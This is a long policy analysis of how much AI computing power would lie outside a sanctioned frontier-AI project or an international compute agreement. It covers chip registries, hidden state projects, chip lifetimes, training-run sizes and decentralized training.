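The information the government collects comes from export licensing. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 lets officials consider, case by case, sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The buyer must show that it screens its own customers and can keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they ship. The licenses the government has required since November for data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries will add to this information.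 These rules apply mainly at the time of export, so they leave out chips already abroad and the 72% of the world's AI computing power that is in the United States.

The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover part of this gap. Within 180 days of the law taking effect, exporters of advanced chips would have to build in a way to verify the chips' location. They would also have to report any chips they learned had been diverted. A congressional committee recommended the bill in 2026, but no such requirement appears to have become law by early December. Nvidia has offered its customers optional software that can show where their chips are.

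The bill's deadline is much shorter than the two years or more that Scher and Thiergart allow for a secure chip, but manufacturers could meet it with software that uses the keys already in their chips. That software might catch a reseller who ships servers to the wrong country, but an agreement between rival governments would need a method much harder to defeat.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

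*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, includes the most detailed estimate so far of what a state could hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies on governments declaring their hardware, so the AI Futures Project had to judge how much a government could leave out.

One view, summarized by Rodriguez and Cox, is that about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that owners could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. The 99% fits the ownership figures if "large" includes sites of a few hundred chips, since universities and small firms hold so little. The figure leaves out gaming cards. It also describes where chips are now, not what governments would declare, so the chips a state hid could come from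 either the 99% or the 1%.

The estimate of hidden computing power is for a Chinese government project and makes these assumptions:

- China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement takes effect.
- Both sides are competent, China at hiding chips and the United States at looking for them.
- The diversion succeeds if the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of it. Mere suspicion does not count as failure.
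- The result is a share of the world's AI computing power on the day the agreement starts.

Under these assumptions, the project would get a median of about 0.5% of the world total, and between 0.1% and 1.4% in 80% of cases. If an agreement started now, the median would be about 250,000 H100e, with a range of 50,000 to 700,000. The authors think a secret American project could divert a similar share, though they studied that case less closely.

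Two absolute figures have circulated with these percentages. Discussions of the plan put the median size of the hidden project at 1.5 million H100e, which is an estimate of what China could obtain, before any allowance for the chance that someone later discovers the project. The other figure, about 500,000 H100e, is the size chosen for the project in one branch of the story.

The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the 80% range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million and includes both figures. Half a percent of 200 million is 1 million. The higher figure, 1.5 million, is 0.5% of 300 million, which the world would reach around the middle of 2029 if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year. A start date a few months later would explain the difference, as would some rounding of the median.

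### How far to trust the 0.5%

The median estimate for a hidden project, about 0.5% of the world's stock, looks low beside the roughly 3% that smugglers had probably moved into China by the end of 2025. Huawei's output that year equaled 2.6% of the world's stock, so a government could reach the median by hiding about a fifth of that output.

The state might still hide less than the smugglers did. Dealers in China sold smuggled chips almost openly, whereas a hidden project would have to gather chips from many owners without any of the sellers, drivers or technicians attracting the attention of foreign intelligence agencies. American analysts have also already estimated both Huawei's output and the number of smuggled chips, so a declaration that left out most of either would look suspicious. But the estimates of smuggled chips are so uncertain that a government could omit 250,000 H100e without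 raising suspicion. The top of the AI Futures Project's range, 1.4%, therefore seems too low to be a safe upper limit, and 3% would be more cautious.

The authors do not claim much precision. They have said that members of their team had different intuitions about hidden projects, and they list the subject among those where further research would help most. One of them estimates a chance of around 20% that a hidden project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other side to act.

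Detection also has to improve as the world's stock grows. To rule out a secret cluster of 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, inspectors would have had to account for 99.5% of all AI computing power. They would need to account for 99.8% today, and 99.95% once the stock reached 200 million. The AI Futures Project argues that a cluster of fixed size also becomes less important as everyone else's computing power grows. In its scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e do AI research, so a hidden project with 500,000 would have only 0.5% as much computing power as the open projects combined.

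That answer holds only if progress depends mainly on computing power. Under *AI 2040*, companies would have to publish their training methods, and one of its authors estimates that about 38% of all progress would then reach a hidden project, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. A single sanctioned project could probably keep its methods secret more easily than a dozen competing companies could, so hidden clusters might threaten it less than they would threaten the arrangement in *AI 2040*.

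Small sites and old chips are the hardest to find, and they matter more as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 took only about 1,000 in 2024. But old chips break down, and an agreement that controlled the factories would cut off replacements. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors would then need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new ones could be added.

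Some critics of the plan doubt that inspectors' lack of skill is the main danger. After the AI Futures Project published the plan, one commenter argued that the American and Chinese governments could each run a larger and better-informed hidden project than any outsider could. If somebody discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would learn of it and either could use it in secret. One reply is that governments frightened enough of AI to sign such an agreement would also be afraid to run a secret project, especially one that might be attacked if discovered. The counterargument is that having the stronger system would still give either government an advantage over the other, however cautious both were when they signed.

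## How much would stay outside under different kinds of sanctioned project?

If governments authorized one developer to build frontier AI and let everyone else keep their chips, about 90% of the world's AI computing power would lie outside the project. A national project that pooled the chips of the five American hyperscalers would leave out 29%. A coalition led by the United States and China that registered every cluster above 16 H100e might lose track of 0.5%, and would also exclude gaming cards and clusters below the threshold.

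The table applies these shares to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and, assuming the shares have not changed, to the roughly 50 million sold by early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Share outside | H100e, end of 2025 | H100e, December 2026 | Could the authorities find these chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer gets the mandate | about 90% | 18 million | 45 million | Nearly all |
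| A national project pools the five hyperscalers | 29% | 5.8 million | 14.5 million | Most |
| A coalition registers clusters above 16 H100e | 0.5% | 100,000 | 250,000 | No |

The 90% and 29% figures cover chips that the project does not use. Most of these have known owners, whom a government can inspect and regulate. The 0.5% figure covers only chips that nobody can find. Some chips would be hidden under any of the three arrangements, so a single-developer monopoly would need a registry too.

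### A mandate for one developer

The 90% figure applies if the mandate goes to OpenAI, which used more computing power than any other developer at the end of 2025. It had about 1.7 million H100e, or 9% of what the world's customers had bought. A mandate for Anthropic would have left 94% outside, and one for SpaceXAI 97%. If OpenAI quadruples its computing power again in 2026, it will have about 7 million H100e, and 86% of the total will lie outside.

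The displaced laboratories would be the main difficulty. DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, two and a half times as much as OpenAI, and their staff know how to train frontier models. These laboratories would have to rely on their existing models for income and would be barred from training better ones. Inspectors would have to enforce that ban at some of the world's largest data centers for as long as the monopoly lasted.

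Reserving every chip sold over the next year for OpenAI would cut the share of computing power outside the project from 86% to about a third, if sales kept growing at their recent pace. Everyone else would still have about 43 million H100e, minus any chips that broke down. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total, so old chips would still matter even if new ones soon made up most of the total.

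### A national project

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, describe a government-started American project that pools private companies' AI hardware. It would spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo program (0.8%) did at its peak, which is about $122 billion or $244 billion a year today. They extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and calculated that the country would have about 27 million H100e to pool by the end of 2027. That would be enough for a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, about two years earlier than the trend in training runs would produce one.

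That projection already looks too low. If the United States still hosts 72% of the world's AI computing power, it has about 36 million H100e now, a year before the projection's target date. Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, although they noted that Google's TPUs made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

They also estimated that 27 million H100e would need only 7.4 gigawatts, which they thought the project could supply at one site. They assumed that the chips would run at 40% of capacity and draw 40% of their full power, and that each year's chips would be 40% more efficient than the previous year's. Fully loaded Blackwell servers need 0.9 kilowatts per H100e, which would bring the total to about 24 gigawatts. A project that pooled the hyperscalers' chips would therefore have to use most of them where they are now, though joining it would change who decides what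 they compute.

Pooling everything would also take computing power away from the hyperscalers' customers and their own products, which a government would be unlikely to accept. The 29% is therefore better read as a minimum for what this kind of project would leave outside. If the project took only the 6.1 million H100e that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, 70% of the world's total would stay outside.

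Of the 5.8 million H100e behind that 29%, CoreWeave and xAI held 1.4 million, and Washington could have ordered both companies to join. Chinese companies owned about a million, and nobody has itemized the owners of the rest. Counting smuggled chips, roughly a third of the 5.8 million was in China, where American rules have no force. Berg and Ho analyzed a national project after a congressional commission recommended a program for "racing to" artificial general intelligence. The project they analyzed has no means of restraining China. A national project could become a monopoly only if Beijing agreed to stay out of the race or something forced it to.

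### A coalition that registers clusters

Scher and colleagues propose their registry to enforce a ban on frontier development. They mention a "globally-monitored AI development project" only as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

Scher and colleagues would require owners to register any cluster above 16 H100e. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, work together on one task, or are linked between machines at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than almost any home connection. An engineering firm with one standard server of eight Blackwells would have to register it, because those chips equal about 18 H100e, but one with eight H100s would not. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because few individuals own that much and partly because smaller groups are too hard to find. They say governments might have to lower the limit to eight.

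The original limit counted only computing speed. In April 2026, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, described how an evader could exploit this by spreading thousands of chips over sites that were each below the limit and training across them. If inspectors found one site, its owner could deny wrongdoing. After MIRI's researcher simulated such networks, the institute added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. According to MIRI, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

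The memory limit matters most for chips with a lot of memory and little speed. Nvidia's H20, the slowed-down model for China, has 96 gigabytes but counts as only 0.15 H100e. An owner could keep 106 of them together without registering under the speed limit alone, but only 13 with the memory limit added. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s. Keeping them all unregistered would take 14,000 sites under the speed limit alone and 115,000 with the memory limit. For the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, the memory limit lowers the maximum from 16 chips to nine.

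Little computing power would legally escape registration. Supporters of the AI Futures Project's plan estimate that 99% of the world's computing power is in large data centers. If so, smaller sites worldwide held at most 200,000 H100e in total at the end of 2025, and many of those sites would be above the registration limit. Gaming cards, with a combined rated speed of about 16 million H100e, would stay outside under every arrangement in the table.

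The 0.5% is the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could hide. Astral Codex Ten's summary of the project's *AI 2040* plan says investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be 750,000 H100e of today's stock. That percentage is close to the top of the project's own range and may be the same number rounded up. The difference matters because the rest of the plan depends on hidden projects being small.

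*AI 2040* does not describe a single project either. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models in the inspected data centers, up to a limit that both governments would raise together. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

### How quickly registration could happen

Scher and colleagues give two timetables that don't match. Their draft text requires each country to locate all its clusters and consolidate them in declared facilities within 120 days. An appendix has a slower schedule:

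| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e |

The slower schedule is more believable, because even sales records and inspections become unreliable for clusters of about 16 chips. It assumes that governments have been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e before the agreement starts. Since most chips are in large clusters, the first ten days would cover most of the computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a government could use the remaining months to break up clusters and hide the pieces.

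After registration, owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips and wait for approval. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, since somebody could otherwise report chips as broken, repair them and use them elsewhere.

### Moving chips and paying their owners

Data centers with more than 10,000 H100e could mostly stay where they are, with cameras, seals and inspectors added. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them into shared, guarded facilities. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do with rented chips.

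Scher and colleagues expect that some of the receiving sites would need more room, but they do not estimate the cost. If 1% of today's stock, or 500,000 H100e, had to move, it would need about 650 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts per H100e. A new AI data center costs around $10 million per megawatt without its chips, so building enough new space would cost about $6.5 billion. That is similar to the estimate of under $10 billion for the first monitoring equipment.

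Governments could also buy the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest buying them outright, paying less for broken ones, and offering cheap electricity to owners who cooperate. The US government must compensate owners when it seizes private property for public use. At 2025 prices, an H100e cost from $14,000 for a Blackwell to $31,000 for an H100. Replacing the 500,000 H100e in small clusters would therefore cost $7 billion to $16 billion, or less at secondhand prices.

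Larger purchases become unaffordable. Buying the 14.5 million H100e outside a national project would cost $200 billion to $450 billion, or roughly one to two years of spending at the Apollo program's peak share of GDP. Buying out everyone except one developer would cost $600 billion or more. Most owners would therefore have to keep their chips and accept limits on their use.

### Limiting what the chips may do

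The least disruptive limit would let owners run existing models but not train large new ones. Training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so inspectors could replace the cables between machines with slower ones and the chips could still run models for customers. Scher and colleagues would also allow caps on a chip's speed or memory speed. Owners would declare what they were computing, and inspectors would rerun some of it to check the results.

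If inspectors had to slow the links inside Nvidia's 72-chip racks as well as those between racks, owners would lose close to half of the racks' capacity for agentic work.

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released many of them for anyone to download, and no agreement could take them back. The draft would therefore let people use these existing models but forbid training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new models.

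Chips that inspectors could not check would have to be switched off, with inspectors or sensors confirming that they stayed off, which is much more expensive. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, and its fleet averaged perhaps 950,000 H100e over the year, or about $17,000 per H100e. At that rate, switching off the 5.8 million H100e outside a national project would have cost about $100 billion a year in lost computing time. The true figure would be lower because older chips rent for less.

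### Disabling chips from a distance

Scher and colleagues would like the coalition to be able to disable chips remotely if an owner stopped cooperating. They cite a 2024 estimate that a mechanism secure against a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since. Adding it to existing chips could take another one to two years, if governments had already located them. Weaker versions could be ready within months as software updates, but owners could refuse to install them.

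In *AI 2040*, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither could defend its data centers there, so each would prepare to destroy its own chips before the other could capture them. Both would keep an agreed, smaller reserve of computing power. If the agreement collapsed, neither side would gain a large new stock to race with.

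Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear weapons deter partly because some would survive a first strike. Exposed data centers would not survive one, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to seize the other's chips early or to destroy its own on a false alarm. Friedman also objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient locations with no interests of their own. The false alarm seems the most serious of these problems, because the plan works only if owners can destroy their chips quickly, which leaves little time to check a warning.

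### Halting or capping production

The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop production at factories that inspectors could not track. It would also let the United States and China cap annual chip production at enough to replace worn-out chips and allow modest growth.

Such a cap would cut chip production by about 90% if 9% of today's 50 million H100e failed each year. Replacing those would take 4.5 million a year, while chip makers are now selling about 11 million a quarter, assuming recent growth has continued. Companies that had planned their factories around growth would lose most of their sales.

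Scher and colleagues considered stopping production entirely and destroying existing chips. A country that broke such an agreement would first have to rebuild the industry, which might take a decade or more and would be easy to notice. They rejected this option because existing chips are useful and they think monitoring can work. But under their proposal, a country that expelled the inspectors would have its chips ready to use, so other governments would have little time to respond.

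### What each month of delay adds

At sales of 11 million H100e a quarter, each month before an agreement starts adds about 3.7 million H100e to the stock it must deal with. That is more than all the chips whose owners nobody had itemized at the end of 2025. If sales keep growing at the same pace, the world will have about 135 million H100e in December 2027. Under the shares in the first table, 120 million would then lie outside a single developer's project, 39 million would lie outside a national one, and almost 700,000 would be hidden from a coalition.

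Talks could speed this up, because buyers who expected governments to cut off sales would have a reason to order early, and a government that planned to cheat would start setting chips aside. A rule that applied to every chip sold after the talks were announced would remove some of the incentive, but only if chip makers kept complete sales records from that date.

### How fast old chips disappear

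The debate about chip lifetimes is mostly about money. According to Fortune (2026), the hyperscalers spread the cost of their chips over five or six years in their accounts, but a critic, Brightman, argues that the chips stop paying for themselves much sooner. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center with a fixed power supply earns several times as much per kilowatt from new chips as from old ones, so at some point its operator does better to replace old chips that still work.

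Developers also stop using older chips for their largest models. Epoch AI studied five chip designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and found that developers trained the last frontier model on a chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The H100 came out in 2022, so it has reached that age.

These lifetimes would not apply after a halt in production. A chip becomes obsolete when something better replaces it, and a halt would stop the replacements. Old chips would become scarce and more valuable, so their owners would run them until they broke. Scher and colleagues describe the life of an AI chip as "only a few years", which fits how long a chip stays competitive better than how long it works.

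Estimates of how long chips physically last vary widely, even when they come from the same machine. Titan, an American supercomputer, ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, takes an average chip lifetime of 2.8 years from a study of Titan and so assumes a failure rate of 0.3 a year. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* uses survival curves from research on Titan, which show that more than 95% of the chips in the best-cooled part of each cabinet still worked after three years. Within that part, more than 90% of the chips in the coolest positions and more than 60% in the warmest still worked after six years.

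A failure rate of 0.3 a year would have left only about 40% of the chips working after three years. The 2.8 years may be the average for only the chips that failed. Better cooling can't explain a gap that large, so the lower failure rates are more credible.

Cloud companies also report keeping old chips in use. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020, and Google has said it has eight-year-old TPUs in constant use. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* notes that Microsoft withdrew three older Nvidia chips from its cloud seven to nine years after their launch, and the V100 after about seven and a half. Microsoft would have bought many of those chips after launch, so the typical chip served for less time.

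Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that a Meta study of training its Llama model found an annual failure rate of 9%. Some faults interrupt training without destroying the chip, so 9% is probably a little high for permanent losses. Critics of the industry's accounts put a realistic lifespan at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six.

The next table shows how much of today's 50 million H100e would still work if production stopped now, assuming a constant failure rate.

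| Chips lost each year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 million | 45 million | 41 million | Titan's best-cooled chips |
| 9% | 38 million | 31 million | 19 million | Meta's training runs |
| 26% | 20 million | 11 million | 2.5 million | *GATE* |

At a loss rate of 9% a year, the stock takes more than seven years to halve. Chips usually fail more often as they age, which would speed up later losses, but about 60% of today's stock is less than a year old. Owners could also take parts from broken servers to keep others running. Hidden chips would probably fail faster, since their owners couldn't send them to the manufacturer for repair.

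Waiting for chips to wear out would therefore do little for an agreement in its first five years, and better algorithms would work against it. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year after a halt, a stock losing 9% of its chips a year could still do about 2.7 times as much work each year as the year before. The limit on unregistered clusters would have to shrink as fast as algorithms improved, from 16 H100e to fewer than two after two years, and soon after that it would cover ordinary gaming computers.

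## What could the chips left outside do?

About 43,000 H100e can do the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run in 90 days. That is 0.2% of the AI computing power that customers had bought by the end of 2025, and less than 0.1% of what they have bought so far. Many holders outside a sanctioned project could therefore do one such run. Far fewer could also do the experiments a developer needs to decide what to train, because these usually take much more computing power than the run itself.

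### From a number of chips to a trained model

Four numbers determine how much training a group of chips can do:

operations = chips × rated operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 is rated at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it achieves 30% of that on average, it does about 2.3 × 10²¹ useful operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Doing 10²⁶ operations in that time would therefore take about 43,000 chips.

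The assumption that chips reach 30% of their rated speed is the least certain input, but it fits two runs whose developers published the details. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for the final run of V3, and Meta used about 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B. The operations these models needed were about 33% and 35%, respectively, of what the chips could have done at full speed. The run estimated here would need only 26,000 chips at half of the rated speed, but 87,000 at 15%.

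### How large training runs are now

Developers usually keep secret how much computation they use to train their models. On December 4, 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). That figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is scored on the results, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

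IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that some of these models advanced the frontier. He said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation Claude was trained with, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their models may have needed more computation. Since June it has recommended that regulators set their threshold for large developers' models at 10²⁵ operations, because a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models.

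"Most" still allows for larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, might have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that a bigger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027 would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a second reference. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of that. The only figure for the newest ones is a rough cost, which Astral Codex Ten puts at more than $100 million each. OpenAI paid about $17,000 per H100e for computing power in 2025. At that price, $100 million buys 5,900 H100e for a year, or about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The true number of operations could be lower if the $100 million includes experiments, or higher if a developer spent well over that amount. The leading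 open-weight models of 2026 probably took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations.

The table converts these runs into chips, at 30% of the rated speed.

| Training run | Operations | H100e to finish in 90 days | H100e to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 430 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 4,100 |
| A $100 million open-weight model (2026) | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 | 5,900 |
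| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 43,000 | 11,000 |
| Largest runs of 2025, by outside estimates | 5 × 10²⁶ | 220,000 | 53,000 |
| Nesov's guess for a 2027 model | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 650,000 | 160,000 |

The formula uses 16-bit speed, while H100e figures such as those in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) use 8-bit speed. The difference seldom matters because most chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but Nesov notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are about 4.4 times as fast. A developer training at 16 bits on Rubin chips would need about 95,000 H100e for the 10²⁶ run, compared with about 22,000 for training entirely at 8 bits on any chip.

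### Copying a model and inventing one

Before a final training run, researchers train many smaller models to test ideas about data, architecture and training methods, and some large runs fail or never become products. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost about $5.6 million, but said the figure left out this earlier research.

The best public estimate of the split between developing models and serving users is for OpenAI. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released took only a minority of the $5 billion.

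Anthropic's disclosure supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI thinks the company probably had more than a million H100e at the end of 2025. At 30% of rated speed, a million H100e do about 9.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so ten models of 10²⁶ operations each would use about a tenth of that. The rest went to experiments, failed runs, customers' requests and any larger models, but this calculation can't determine how much each used.

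In an illustrative example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), research and development on AI capabilities takes 66% of the computing power at a company that isn't holding back. At a company that has agreed to slow down, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The example is part of a proposal for companies to log every chip-hour by type of work, so that auditors could check a slowdown. Dean and Larsen argue that such logs would be too easy to game on their own, and that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

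Anthropic's 10²⁶ figure is therefore a good guide to how much computing a developer needs to copy a 2026 model if it already knows the method. The figure doesn't reliably indicate how much is needed to discover the method, because Anthropic had a fleet more than 20 times the size of a 43,000-chip cluster available for that search.

That difference affects how much of a threat outsiders pose to a sanctioned project. An outsider who only wants to match last year's models may need just a single training run, but an outsider who wants to overtake the project has to do its own research.

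### How fast a small project would progress

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden project with a few hundred thousand H100e to progress slowly. In *AI 2040*, such a project has about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. It also can't easily use the best legal AI systems as researchers, because inspectors monitor how customers use them. *AI 2040* estimates a chance of around 10% that a hidden project would escape detection and build, before 2040, AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually every task. It estimates a chance of about 50% that the agreement itself would collapse or badly weaken by then.

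A simple model gives a sense of how much the shortage of chips would slow the project down. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors of *AI 2040*. In it, the speed of software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

A hidden project with as much research labor as the leading laboratory but a thirtieth of its computing power would progress at 22% of the leader's pace. If it also had only a tenth of the labor, it would progress at 6% of the leader's pace and need about 16 years to do what the leader does in one.

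The exponents are assumptions, and changing them affects the two projects differently. If the exponents were 0.75 for labor and 0.25 for computing power, the project with equal labor would reach 43% of the leader's pace, but the one short of both labor and computing power would reach only 8%. A hidden project would probably be short of both, because it would have to recruit quietly and because AI agents, which now do a growing part of the research, also need chips.

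The evaluation group METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI doing the work. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to give its researchers more chips, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to below 50%. If that is right, a project that gained AI researchers without gaining chips would speed up much less than Anthropic did.

*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps only 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. A project with a fixed number of hidden chips could not keep scaling up its runs.

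A hidden project can use other people's discoveries, which weakens the case for slow progress. Under *AI 2040*, companies could no longer release new open-weight models after 2030, but they would have to publish methods that would let any company with the same computing power build a comparable one. To limit this leak, which one author puts at 38% of all progress, the plan would have legal companies advance mainly by using more chips, a gain that others can't copy from a paper.

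The plan can allow this openness only if clusters big enough to use the published methods are inspected. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines that condition, because a run of under 10²⁶ operations needs so few chips that unmonitored hardware may already be close to dangerous. Another commenter in the thread concludes that hidden projects are easier than the plan assumes, and that a pause could not last as long.

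According to Nesov, what the chips left outside could do depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. If training Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the algorithms found since then are three times as efficient, training a model of the same strength would still take 10²⁶. Finishing that run in 90 days would require 2,700 times the 16 H100e that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unregistered.

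Each argument seems right about a different kind of holder. The disclosure hardly changes what a small unregistered group could do, but it improves the prospects of a state with a hidden cluster. By the AI Futures Project's median estimate, China could hide 250,000 H100e, enough to complete a 10²⁶ run every 16 days. Such a project would have enough chips for final runs but too few for research, and published methods would ease that shortage.

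As a monopoly, the sanctioned project could keep its new methods secret, so less would leak later. But staff from the displaced laboratories would already know the methods in use when it began, and secrecy rules could not remove that knowledge.

Leaked methods may also help small projects less. Davidson (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements do little or even harm in small training runs and help only in large ones. In an invented example, a design that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient makes a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. A university with a few hundred chips would gain much less from a leak than the headline rate of algorithmic progress suggests. The hidden state project would gain nearly the full amount, since its final runs could be as large as Anthropic's.

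Some critics worry about a sudden discovery, such as a more brain-like design that needs very little computing power. One reply is that such leaps have rarely come from work far below the frontier's scale, even though researchers have been free to look for brain-like designs for many years. A sanctioned project would not make these discoveries more likely, but it would do little to prevent them.

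### Can scattered chips be pooled?

Ordinary training would be far too slow over the internet, because the chips must share their results after every step. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In experiments with small models and at most eight groups of chips, it cut communication about 500-fold with no loss of quality.

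Later runs used the same idea over real distances. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites on three continents. The chips spent 83% of the time computing, or 96% when all were in the United States. These percentages measure time not lost to communication, so they are not comparable with the 30% in the formula.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment) in the data. INTELLECT-1 was trained on about a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²² operations. The largest well-documented run of this kind, Covenant-72B, followed in early 2026. It had 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations. The run used about 20 groups of eight B200s at a time.

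Astral Codex Ten wrote in July 2026 that the largest successful decentralized training run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. That matches Covenant-72B's share of a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B is about 0.5% of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is now the upper limit for most Claude models. The gap is narrower than it looked in the summer because the frontier models turned out to be smaller.

Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, internet runs would close a thousandfold gap in five years and reach a fixed target of 10²⁶ in less than two. But the early projects were tiny, so adding a few machines could multiply the size of a run. A run 200 times as large as Covenant-72B, finished in the same time, would need more than 70,000 H100e,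 and volunteers are unlikely to supply that many.

All these runs also used data center chips with fast links inside each site, so they are weak evidence that anyone could pool gaming cards. Those cards have a combined rated speed of about 16 million H100e, spread over some 200 million computers.

A MIRI researcher reviewed the published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator that extrapolates from them to larger networks than anyone has tried, including the loss of quality as more sites take part. In the simulation, training a frontier-scale model on small unregistered groups of chips is possible in principle but takes tens of thousands of sites, each of which needs technicians to install and maintain the hardware.

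So many sites would be hard to keep secret. If each of 20,000 caretakers had even a one in 10,000 chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 86%. The simulation could be wrong in either direction because it extrapolates over a factor of 200 or more, and MIRI has an interest in showing that its proposed agreement would work. MIRI's summary appeared in April, before Anthropic's disclosure, so the simulated runs may also be larger than an evader would need.

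Pooling a few big clusters is much easier than pooling many small ones. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centers in 2023, using fast private connections. Distance would be an inconvenience for an outside developer with 10,000 chips at each of five sites, but it would be the main engineering problem for one with 16 chips at each of 3,000 sites.

### Which chips matter most

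The next table shows how long some of the holders outside a project would need for a 10²⁶ run with their chips at 30% of rated speed. It assumes that each holder could use all its chips together, which understates the time for CoreWeave because its chips are spread across many data centers.

| Holder | H100e | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, end of 2025 | 850,000 | 5 days |
| Chips China could hide, median estimate | 250,000 | 16 days |
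| Huawei's Horinger data center | 81,000 | 7 weeks |
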